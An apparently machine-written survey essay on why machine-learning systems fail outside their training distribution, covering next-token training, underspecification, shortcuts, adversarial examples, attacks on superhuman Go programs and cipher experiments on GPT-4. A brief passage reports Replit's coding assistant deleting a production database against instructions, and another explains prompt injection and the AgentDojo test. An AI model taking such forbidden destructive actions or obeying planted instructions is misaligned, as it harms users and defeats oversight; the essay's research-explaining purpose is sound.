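# Why machine-learning systems are brittle: next-token prediction and failures outside the training distribution

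## Next-token prediction, training distributions and what counts as brittle

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that developers train on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. Large AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet, as Melanie Mitchell points out in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), they sometimes fail at elementary-school problems. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example of this unevenness. The researchers gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, a sentence in a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. When the shift was 13, GPT-4 decoded the sentence correctly: "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the shift was 12, it wrongly answered: "Wait, we are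 not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

A person who can undo one of these shifts can undo the other. GPT-4 does better on one than the other because of the text it learned from. People on internet forums use the 13-letter shift to hide spoilers, and McCoy and colleagues estimate that it is over 100 times as common online as the 12-letter shift. A later OpenAI model, o1-preview, did about equally well on both when the hidden sentence was ordinary, but McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) still found a gap on less likely sentences in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. Brittleness is the usual word for a large loss of performance after a change to the input that should matter little or not at all.

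### What the training rewards

Before training, software splits the text into tokens, the units that a model reads and writes. A token is usually a word or part of a word. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives "democracy" and the prefix "re" as examples, and puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. At each position in the training text, the model reads the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Next-token prediction, or autoregression, means adjusting the model so that it gives a high probability to the token that came next in the text.

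These predictions are enough to assign a probability to any text, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each taken given what came before:

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

The upright bar reads "given", and longer texts simply add more factors. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum of the negative logarithms of these factors. Take the text "the dog barked", suppose that each word is one token, and invent some probabilities for a half-trained model:

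| Token | Probability, given the tokens before it | Loss (negative natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| dog | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| barked | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| whole text | 0.0001 | 9.21 |

The probability of the text is the product of its token probabilities, and its loss is the sum of the token losses. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. For comparison, a model that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over that vocabulary would give each token a probability of 0.00003125, for a loss of 10.37 per token and 31.12 for the three. If an adjustment to the half-trained model raises the probability of "barked" from 0.10 to 0.20, the loss on the text drops by 0.69, to 8.52. Training consists of a huge number of small adjustments like this one.

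Cross-entropy compares two probability distributions. In next-token prediction, one of them puts all its weight on the token that actually came next, so the loss depends only on the probability the model gave that token. The loss therefore reflects whether a statement is true or a decoded message is correct only insofar as the training text was itself true and correct. It is also summed over all the text, so a cipher that appears 100 times as often as another counts for roughly 100 times as much in the total, and a model can do very badly on the rarer one with almost no effect on its overall loss.

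During training, the model learns to predict each token from the correct preceding text, never from its own output. This is called teacher forcing. If the document says "the dog" but the model gives "cat" the highest probability after "the", its next prediction is still based on "the dog". Teacher forcing is efficient because the computer can score every position of a document in parallel.

### From predictor to assistant

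When the trained model writes, it has no correct text to follow. It draws a token at random according to its probabilities, adds that token to the text, and repeats. A setting called the temperature controls how often it draws less probable tokens. If three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then at a temperature of 0.5 they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and as the temperature approaches zero, the top candidate's probability approaches 1. McCoy and colleagues ran GPT-4 at a temperature of zero, so the sentence about the apocalypse was not the result of an unlucky draw.

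A model trained only to predict the next token makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, continued the text "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009, much as a scraped web page might. A model with further training gave only a two-sentence answer.

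That further training is called post-training. Some of it uses the same next-token loss on chosen examples of questions and good answers, and some uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole responses and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a second model that imitates human preferences, or from a program that checks whether a mathematics answer is right.

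A chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. At first, users obtained one by asking the model to think step by step. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained by reinforcement learning to use a long chain of thought. Lambert describes a common practice in which developers keep only the training problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 per cent of the time, because problems it always or never solves provide no training signal.

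An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a browser or a code interpreter, over many steps, so a wrong continuation can lead to a harmful action. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes how Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database in 2025 despite instructions not to.

### Inside and outside the training distribution

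A model's training distribution describes how likely different inputs are to occur in the data it learns from. An input is out of distribution if similar inputs were rare or absent in that data, so an input can be more or less out of distribution.

The idea is easiest to grasp when researchers construct the training data themselves. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a small language model on a million solutions to the 15-puzzle, a game of sliding numbered tiles into order. Each solution started from a random arrangement. The model then solved 99.9 per cent of new random boards, but when given a board one move from completion, it made a few moves and lost. It assigned a probability of over 97 per cent to its first mistakes. Only about one random board in three million lies within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random starting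 boards would include, on average, fewer than one that easy, which made the easiest starting boards the least familiar to the model.

*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does something similar with language. It starts from a collection of short stories that GPT-4 wrote, which ought to contain no spelling mistakes, and uses a model that reads them letter by letter. A typo is then certain to be new to that model. The researchers used a toy setup because it is hard to find anything that is certain to be new to a model with a very large training set.

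Part of that difficulty is secrecy. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* that outsiders often see only part of the training data of commercial models, or none of it. It is also hard to detect whether a model met a supposedly unfamiliar test set during training. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tried two detection methods on two families of models, OPT and OLMo2, and in most cases the results were inconclusive. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can look robust on an unfamiliar-looking test because the test happens to resemble something in its training data, and still fail when the goal or the form of the interaction changes.

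Training in several stages further complicates what counts as out of distribution. Wang and colleagues define the term separately for each stage. An input is out of distribution for a stage if it is unlikely under that stage's data, for instance if its probability falls below a chosen threshold. A programming request in an odd format may be likely under the next-token training data but unlikely under the data used later to train the model on instructions. In that case the model has the knowledge but fails to follow the instruction, which requires a different remedy than missing knowledge would.

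The definition by stages is useful, but its threshold is less useful if taken literally. The three-word example above already had a probability of one in 10,000, and any particular page of ordinary prose has a probability far below any reasonable threshold. The test should be whether the *kind* of input is rare, and somebody has to decide what counts as a kind. GPT-4's failure could be classed as a failure on shift ciphers, which are fairly common online, or on shift ciphers of 12, which are not. Calling an input out of distribution because the model failed on it also makes the explanation circular. Bhatia's puzzle avoids this because anyone can calculate how rare the easy boards are without consulting the model.

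### Three kinds of brittleness

A system may be brittle when its input changes naturally, when an adversary chooses the input, or when the same input is repeated. Each case needs its own test, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

Natural change is any change made without intent to harm, such as a customer writing "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", or a database returning its fields in a new order. Rabanser and colleagues run the same tasks in original and altered form, then divide accuracy on the altered tasks by accuracy on the originals. An agent that falls from 80 to 60 per cent scores 0.75. They use the same ratio for rewordings, changes in the software around the agent, and faults such as a tool that times out. GPT-4's trouble with the 12-letter shift is a failure under natural change, since no one had tuned the sentence to defeat that model.

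When an adversary tunes the input, average performance on ordinary inputs is no longer informative. If a certain wording makes a model misbehave but turns up by chance in only one request in a million, an ordinary test will almost surely miss it, while an attacker who finds it can send it repeatedly. The most important attack on agents is prompt injection, in which someone places text in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model obeys it as an instruction. Tests for prompt injection need to include an attacker. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes one such test, AgentDojo, which records how many tasks an agent completes without an attack, how many it completes under attack, and how often the attack achieves its goal. Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out of their study, so a high robustness score on their scale does not show that an agent is secure.

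A model can give different answers to the same input on repeated runs, because of random sampling or small rounding differences in the computation. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If a model succeeds 90 per cent of the time and its attempts are independent, pass@8 is almost 1 while pass^8 is 0.43. Pass@8 is the right measure for someone who can check eight answers and keep a good one, such as a mathematician with a proof checker, but a bank that needs all eight transfers to go to the right account should use pass^8. Consistency alone doesn't make an agent reliable, since an agent that fails a task every time is also perfectly consistent.

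### An argument in four steps

Each step in the argument for expecting language models to be brittle can be disputed. The training objective rewards likely continuations, and many different internal solutions score nearly the same on the training data. Some of those solutions fail on unusual inputs, and the training score doesn't show which ones. Engineers who build on such a model should therefore plan for it to fail.

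Researchers agree on the formula for the loss but disagree about how much of a finished model's behaviour it explains. In 2023, McCoy and colleagues analysed only next-word training because they conjectured that it shapes a model more than the much shorter training on instructions does. The 2026 edition of Lambert's book describes reinforcement learning as an essential part of training for the leading models, and reinforcement learning can reward correct answers rather than likely ones. An older objection is that predicting text well requires a network to learn about the world the text describes, as Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023. Yann LeCun and Jacob Browning had written in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. The two sides are closer on brittleness than this suggests, since The Yale Review also quotes a more recent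 remark by Sutskever that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

The claim that many solutions score alike rests on shortcuts, which are rules that give right answers on the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. Mitchell's example is a network from 2018 that classified photographs of skin lesions with high accuracy. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because rulers tended to appear beside malignant lesions in its training images. That network did not predict tokens, and anything that learns from examples can learn shortcuts, so pointing to one does not show that next-token prediction is to blame. One can also argue that varied data remove shortcuts, since a ruler would no longer predict malignancy if enough training images showed harmless moles next to rulers. How many shortcuts survive in trillions of tokens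 of text is an empirical question.

Bhatia's puzzle clearly demonstrates failure on unusual inputs. A procedure that solved every board and one that failed on the easy boards would have scored almost the same on his training data. But his model is small and was trained on a narrow range of data, and a critic may say that developers of large models can find and fill the gaps. Wang and colleagues answer that no one can list in advance every situation a widely used model will encounter. It is still unclear how large the problem is. McCoy and colleagues claim only that rare tasks are harder for these models than common ones, not that the models cannot do them. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, add that a failure may reflect the phrasing of the question or the method of testing rather than a missing ability.

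The advice to plan for failure is the strongest part of the argument, largely because it doesn't depend on the rest. Rabanser and colleagues take their standards from aviation, nuclear power and car-making, where certification requires engineers to limit the damage from a failure, whatever its cause. People still disagree about how much caution is justified, and a tool that drafts birthday greetings needs less than one with write access to a database. If the account of training is right, we can also expect the failures to occur on inputs that were rare in the training data, which are not always the inputs a person would find hard.

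## Why low error in training leaves behaviour on unusual inputs open

A model's error rate is an average, and the inputs that occur most often dominate it. Suppose that a model always fails on one kind of input and never on anything else. If that kind makes up 0.1 per cent of the training data, the model's error rate in training is 0.1 per cent. If it makes up 20 per cent of what people later send, the error rate in use is 20 per cent, although nothing about the model has changed. The sum is the same for a language model, a spam filter or a program that reads X-rays:

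error rate = (share of the rare kind × error on it) + (share of everything else × error on that)

Developers normally test a model on held-out data, which are examples from the same source that they kept out of training. This exposes a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but inputs that are rare in the training data are just as rare in the held-out data. If one input in 1,000 is of a particular kind, a test of 1,000 examples will contain one on average and has a 37 per cent chance of containing none.

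Theory puts a limit on the damage, though not a comforting one. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, give the standard form of the result, in which D is the training distribution, D′ is the distribution in use, and d is a distance between them:

|accuracy on D − accuracy on D′| ≤ d(D, D′)

One such distance, total variation, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. In the example that gap is 19.9 percentage points (20 minus 0.1), and accuracy falls by the same amount, from 99.9 to 80 per cent, so the example is the worst case the theorem allows. Guaranteeing a smaller drop would require knowing which inputs the model gets wrong.

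### Equal scores, different models

Training often doesn't determine which inputs a model will fail on, so engineers can't count on finding the weak spots once and working around them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) reported this finding in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that score about equally well on held-out data.

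Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model of contagion, the number of infected people at first grows at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference, so a growth rate of 0.1 fits β = 0.15 with D = 20 as well as it fits β = 0.6 with D = 2. But the model predicts that 30 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak if D is 20, and 1.5 per cent if D is 2. The forecast can depend on the value of D from which the fitting program happened to start.

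The researchers then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. They did much the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a far bigger collection. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

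| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet copies had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their accuracies spread more than 20 times as widely on pixelated ones. The researchers detected no correlation between a copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs and its accuracy on corrupted ones.

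Models that score alike on the usual test can differ far more than this on unusual inputs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the usual test. Some questions in a harder test swapped subject and object, such as whether "the lawyer visited the doctor" follows from "the doctor visited the lawyer". Accuracy on these ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent. BERT learned by filling in blanked-out words, not by next-token prediction, so next-token prediction cannot be the cause here.

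Some variation between copies is just noise from testing on a limited number of examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes 1,000 training runs for each of two sizes of BERT on another task. For the smaller size, test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was only 0.21. For the larger size, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the variation was real. A range from 0 to 66 is much too large to be this kind of noise. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) summarises later work on the 100 copies, which found that copies that used grammar and copies that treated a sentence as a bag of words occupy separate regions of low loss. More training of the same kind is therefore unlikely to turn one sort into the other.

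### The same problem in language models

Language models have more room than most systems to differ on unusual inputs, because almost every possible text is missing from their training data. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that the next-token loss cannot single out one model, however much data there is, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability.

One experiment uses a toy language whose texts, such as "aaabbb", follow two rules: they contain equal numbers of a's and b's, and no a comes after a b. No text in the language begins with "abaa", so what a model writes after that opening has no effect on its loss. A model that had learned the counting rule separately from the ordering rule would add two b's, while another could add anything. The researchers trained an ordinary model, which kept the counting rule on 43.7 per cent of such openings, averaged over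 20 runs. They trained two more with an extra signal that pushed one towards the rule on these openings and the other away from it. All three reached the same test loss, but they differed widely in how often they kept the rule.

Few openings are strictly impossible in real text, but a similar argument works for very rare ones. Suppose that one document in a billion ends with a certain yes-or-no question, and that the right answer should have a probability of 0.9 but a model gives it 0.001. The model's average loss per document rises by about six billionths. Reizinger and colleagues prove a result of this kind for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. For one idealised type of training text, they construct a model whose loss is as close to perfect as one likes but which still gets long prompts of this sort wrong.

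Language models need not behave at random on unusual inputs, however. An untrained network never kept the counting rule, so the 43.7 per cent figure shows that the network's design and training method favour some solutions over others, which researchers call inductive bias. Krishnan (2025), in *Epicycles All The Way Down*, gives an informal version of the argument, that many more programs could have generated a pattern than there are patterns. But he also says next-token prediction has succeeded because it has found the right kind of program so often.

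Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, come closer to measuring how far the training data determine a model's predictions. They compared the probabilities that models trained with different seeds gave to each token. The models converged faster and more reliably on frequent tokens than on infrequent ones. After an early period of divergence, larger models became more similar again, but smaller ones did not. Scale may therefore narrow the range of models that training can produce, though models that agree can still be wrong.

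### Shortcuts

Training often favours a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that many of deep learning's failures are symptoms of this one problem. They note related problems in animal psychology and in education, where a student may memorise past exam answers instead of learning the material.

D'Amour and colleagues cite another skin-lesion classifier, which relied on surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought cancerous. The ink was informative, since a doctor may have known things about the patient that the photograph does not show. A network that ignored it would have scored worse on held-out photographs, so retraining with a new seed would not remove the flaw. Underspecification is easier to fix, because a good model and a bad one then score alike, and a developer can use an extra test to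 pick the good one without losing ordinary accuracy. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) shows mathematically how the harder case arises in linear regression, where relying on a misleading feature can lower the ordinary test loss while raising the lowest possible loss on data where that feature no longer goes with the answer.

A language model can use grammar as a similar shortcut. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is nonsense with the same sequence of parts of speech. For a controlled test, the researchers took OLMo-2, a family of openly available language models, and trained it further on 21,606 examples in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern. The largest version, with 13 billion parameters,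 then completed 94 per cent of facts correctly when the pattern matched the subject, but 40 per cent when the same facts appeared in another subject's pattern. When the researchers kept the usual pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, the model still gave the original answer 93 per cent of the time.

In this experiment the researchers planted the link between grammar and subject, so the size of the drop shows what a model can learn, not how often commercial models have learned it. Their tests on existing data gave more mixed results. One task was to judge the mood of tweets, with synonyms always replacing key words. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 scored 85 per cent with the subject's own sentence pattern and 48 per cent with a pattern from another subject. The score of Llama-4-Maverick, a much larger model from Meta, did not fall, but it was only 33 per cent with the subject's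 own pattern.

Ordinary datasets contain such links without anyone planting them. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) uses pairs of sentences, where the task is to say whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A small classifier that read both sentences was right 89.4 per cent of the time. One of the same design that read only the second was right 61.6 per cent of the time, although the question makes no sense without the first sentence and guessing would give 33.3 per cent. This proves that a shortcut was available, but not that the classifier with both sentences used it.

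More varied training can weaken shortcuts, but it can also lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) trained two models that take both images and text as input on growing numbers of misleading examples. Both models improved on types of misleading example that were absent from their training, but they got worse on ordinary pictures. Some of their earlier accuracy on those pictures may have come from the shortcuts.

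### Adversarial examples

In 2013 *Intriguing properties of neural networks* described pictures that a network misclassifies even though they look the same to a person as pictures it classifies correctly. It proposed that such pictures are extremely improbable yet lie close to virtually every ordinary picture, much as a number picked at random from a line is almost never a fraction but always has fractions arbitrarily near it. An ordinary test set, however large, would then almost never contain one, but an adversary can present such pictures as often as he likes.

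Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler cause. Consider a classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If w is the list of weights, x the picture and η a small change to it, then

w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

The attacker may change each value by at most ε, and does the most damage by moving every value in the direction of its weight's sign. Each value then adds ε times the size of its weight. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, and each value, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves by 0.01, the score shifts by

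150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 15

A change of one hundredth in brightness is hard to see, but many such changes can add up. If a linear classifier has 150,000 inputs and every weight has size 0.01, an attack that matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight shifts the score by 15. When the score is the logarithm of the odds, that shift multiplies the odds by more than three million. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by about 0.04. This is why a network can tolerate random noise and still fail under an attack no larger than the noise.

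Deep networks are not linear, but the same idea works on them. In the fast gradient sign method, the attacker computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), this method produces error rates of around 63 to 69 per cent on ImageNet. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the linear explanation the generally accepted one.

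The linear explanation can be wrong even though it yields successful attacks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks behave less linearly in the direction from a picture to its attacked version than in a random direction, which is the reverse of what the explanation assumes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traced the problem to the data. Photographs contain faint patterns that predict the right label but that people cannot make sense of. Using these patterns makes a network more accurate on ordinary pictures, but it also lets an attacker fool the network by altering them without visibly changing the picture. In one experiment, a network could learn even when these fragile patterns were the only ones that matched the labels. On this account, low error and vulnerability partly have the same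 source.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds to this account by arguing that some attacks use no pattern in the data and instead exploit a weakness in one particular network. Other work looks at superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, so an attacker can disturb one feature through the others. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) presents evidence that this overlap is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable. There is still no widely accepted explanation for adversarial examples, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) acknowledges.

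### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

These failures occur even in highly capable systems, such as the best programs for the board game Go, which far exceed any human player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, a leading open-source program. It won over 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that amateurs easily defeat opponents of this kind. The attack tricks KataGo into losing a large group of stones that forms a ring. It also worked on other superhuman programs without any adjustment, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided.

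*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tests three defences for KataGo, a Go program that learns by playing against itself. KataGo's developer had begun the first, which starts a small share of the program's practice games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions typical of the attack. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to train against each other. For the third, they used a different type of network inside the program. The first two defences stopped the old attacks almost completely, so the researchers trained new attackers against the improved programs.

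| Defence | New attack | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on attack positions | Variant of the ring attack | 92% | 8% |
| Practice on attack positions | Trap in which KataGo gives away two stones and the rules then bar its recapture | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring attack with a smaller inner group | 90% | 26% |
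| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring attack with an elongated shape | 81% | under 5% |

More look-ahead search made the attacks less effective but did not end them. A further ring attack still won 56 per cent of games against a stronger KataGo from May 2024 that used 65,536 steps of search per move, about a thousand times what it needs for superhuman play. The program with a different type of network also lost to ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect self-play, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never lose a game through misjudging a ring. They present self-play as the most likely remaining cause but do not claim to have demonstrated it. The variants hardly differ to a person, and beginners can learn to defend against all of them. The programs learned to defend against each variant they practised on, but those defences did not reliably work against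 the next one.

Self-play has produced similar weaknesses in much smaller games. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) examines an adversary that removes some of a player's legal moves, mainly in simplified versions of poker. When the adversary chose which moves to remove, it did 2.2 times as much damage as random removal in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. Extra training did not help the players recover. Some of the players were tables of values with no neural network, so this kind of failure does not require a deep network.

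### When better ordinary accuracy carries over

There is considerable evidence, however, that accuracy on ordinary test data often predicts accuracy on shifted data. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, and plotted each model's accuracy on ordinary test data against its accuracy on shifted data. For many kinds of shift, the points fell almost exactly on a line. With a newly collected version of the test set, ordinary accuracy accounted for 99.7 per cent of the variation in shifted accuracy across 1,060 models. With satellite pictures from later years, the figure was 98.4 per cent. The relationship held for old and new methods, and for large and small training sets.

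The lines are straight on a scale that stretches differences near 0 and 100 per cent. In an example with a slope of 0.7, a model with 95 per cent ordinary accuracy gets about 87.5 per cent on shifted data, and one with 99 per cent gets about 94.8. Both models lose accuracy on the shifted data, but the second is still more accurate than the first.

Miller and colleagues also show where the relation breaks down. In one dataset, the task is to detect tumours in images of breast tissue from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95 per cent ordinary accuracy scored between about 50 per cent, which is chance level, and 95 per cent on the new hospital's images. Adding random noise to pictures also weakened the linear relation, with ordinary accuracy accounting for only 44 per cent of the variation. When the noise had the same statistical structure as the pictures, ordinary accuracy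 accounted for 93 per cent. In their mathematical explanation, the linear relation appears when the direction of the shift is independent of the model. It need not hold when an adversary who knows the model chooses the direction that lowers its accuracy most. This fits what happened to KataGo, which was the stronger player by any ordinary measure.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when some training labels are wrong and the data contain many irrelevant features, models that are more accurate on data like their training data can do worse, rather than better, on shifted data.

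The results on underspecification are compatible with the lines. BiT scored about 10 points higher than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs and, as the lines predict, did clearly better on every altered set. Copies of the same network had ordinary scores within a fraction of a point of each other, and those scores were little guide to how the copies would do on the altered sets. A large gain in ordinary accuracy is therefore decent evidence of better performance under natural shifts, at least for images, but similar scores are no evidence that two models will fail alike. A line also describes average accuracy on an existing shifted test set. If a kind of input also makes up only 0.1 per cent of that set, a model can fail on all of it and stay within a tenth of a point of the line.

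## How next-token training pulls answers towards likely text

Test scores don't show which unusual inputs a model will get wrong, but its training task offers some clues. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, 2024) uses the task a system was trained on to predict the errors it is likely to make. The paper calls this the teleological approach, after the Greek word for a goal, and compares it to reasoning in biology. Clark's nutcracker buries thousands of seeds a year and digs them up months later, while the scrub jay, a related bird, depends much less on buried seeds. A biologist who knew only this would expect the nutcracker to do better in a test of spatial memory, and it does.

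Ku and colleagues argue that the approach suits AI systems because people define the training objective explicitly, whereas the inner workings are hard to interpret. It can also find errors that ordinary testing misses. For example, someone checking whether a model can decode a cipher would probably encrypt a batch of natural sentences, perhaps including some with capitals or punctuation. Because people wrote all those sentences to mean something, the test would not show that the model does worse on sentences nobody is likely to write.

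### What Bayes' rule predicts

Suppose that a model has to decode a message. Next-token training favours the output with the highest P(output | input), its probability given the ciphered text. Bayes' rule, a standard identity of probability theory, splits the comparison between two candidate outputs, A and B, into two parts:

P(A | input) / P(B | input) = [P(input | A) / P(input | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

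The first ratio on the right is the evidence, which measures how much better A accounts for the ciphered text than B does. The second is the prior, which measures how much more common A is than B as text, regardless of the message.

One of the test sentences was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" In rot-13, the usual name for the 13-letter shift, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja", so the last letter determines which word is right. GPT-4 still wrote "own". Some invented numbers show how this can happen. If the model's decoding of the cipher favours "owl" by 20 to 1, but "own" is 1,000 times as likely at the end of such a sentence, the odds on "owl" are 20 × 1/1,000 = 0.02. That is a probability of 0.02/1.02, or about 2 per cent, so the model would never write "owl" at a temperature of zero.

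The prior would not matter if the model computed the cipher exactly. "Own" can never become "bjy", so P(input | own) would be zero, and zero times any prior is zero. With the same prior of 1,000 to 1 against "owl", its probability depends on the evidence as follows:

| Evidence in favour of "owl" | Probability of "owl" |
|---|---|
| 20 to 1 | 2% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 50% |
| 100,000 to 1 | 99% |
| Exact computation | 100% |

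Neural networks seldom give anything a probability of exactly zero, so the prior nearly always has some influence. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained on this problem should behave much as if it carried out this multiplication, not that GPT-4 does so internally. The error is also not inevitable, because a perfect next-token predictor would have learned the cipher and would write "owl". The pull towards likely text comes from next-token training combined with incomplete learning, and it should weaken as a model masters a task.

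### Eleven tasks for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

McCoy and colleagues tested the prediction on the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using eleven tasks that included decoding ciphers, reversing word order, sorting and counting. They chose tasks on which the models would make mistakes, because a model that is always right has no pattern of errors to study. The effect sizes therefore don't indicate how often these models failed in everyday use.

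To vary how likely the right answer was, the researchers took 100 sentences from GlobalVoices, an online news service. They made a second set by replacing some of the words with improbable ones of the same length, and a third by shuffling the words of the second. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" In the cipher task, the encrypted versions of all three sets were similarly improbable, so the sets differed mainly in the probability of the answer. GPT-4's accuracy fell on every task of this kind:

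| Task | Accuracy, likely answers | Accuracy, unlikely answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of the words | 97% | 53% |
| Turn Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

The answers in the acronym task were single words, from common ones such as "stopped" to rare ones such as "Gamelin". In the swapping task, the input and output share most of their text, so unlikely inputs could explain part of the drop in accuracy, though further experiments indicated that unlikely outputs were the main cause.

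The errors are better evidence than the averages, because Bayes' rule also predicts which wrong answers a model will give. For the set that included the owl sentence, the researchers took ordinary sentences and replaced one word in each with a similar-looking but implausible word. Both models produced the plausible original more often than the correct, altered sentence. GPT-4 turned "otters" into "others" and "a very beige responsibility" into "a very big responsibility".

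When GPT-4 could barely decode a cipher, it produced likely text almost regardless of the input. Given text with each letter shifted by 10 places, it answered with a motivational saying often credited to Aristotle in one case and the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" in another. Its answers for this shift were on average 68.4 single-letter edits away from the correct text, compared with 3.4 for rot-13.

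#### Common and rare versions of a task

The frequency of a task should also matter, because a model sees more examples of a common task and learns it better. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the sentences in shift ciphers with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, but fewer than 3 per cent for each of the other 22 shifts. Those three shifts are the most common in C4, a large collection of web text. Difficulty can't explain the pattern, since GPT-4 scored 82 per cent with a shift of 1 and 76 per cent with a shift of 3, but 2 per cent with a shift of 2.

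Pig Latin moves the consonants at the start of a word to the end and adds "ay". For words that begin with a vowel, its variants add "way", "ay", "yay" or "hay". The researchers found 68 mentions of the "way" variant in the Pile, another large text collection, 46 of "ay", 26 of "yay" and 8 of "hay". GPT-4's accuracy in turning English into Pig Latin rose with the frequency of the variant, from 23 to 42 per cent, although the variants differ by at most one letter per affected word.

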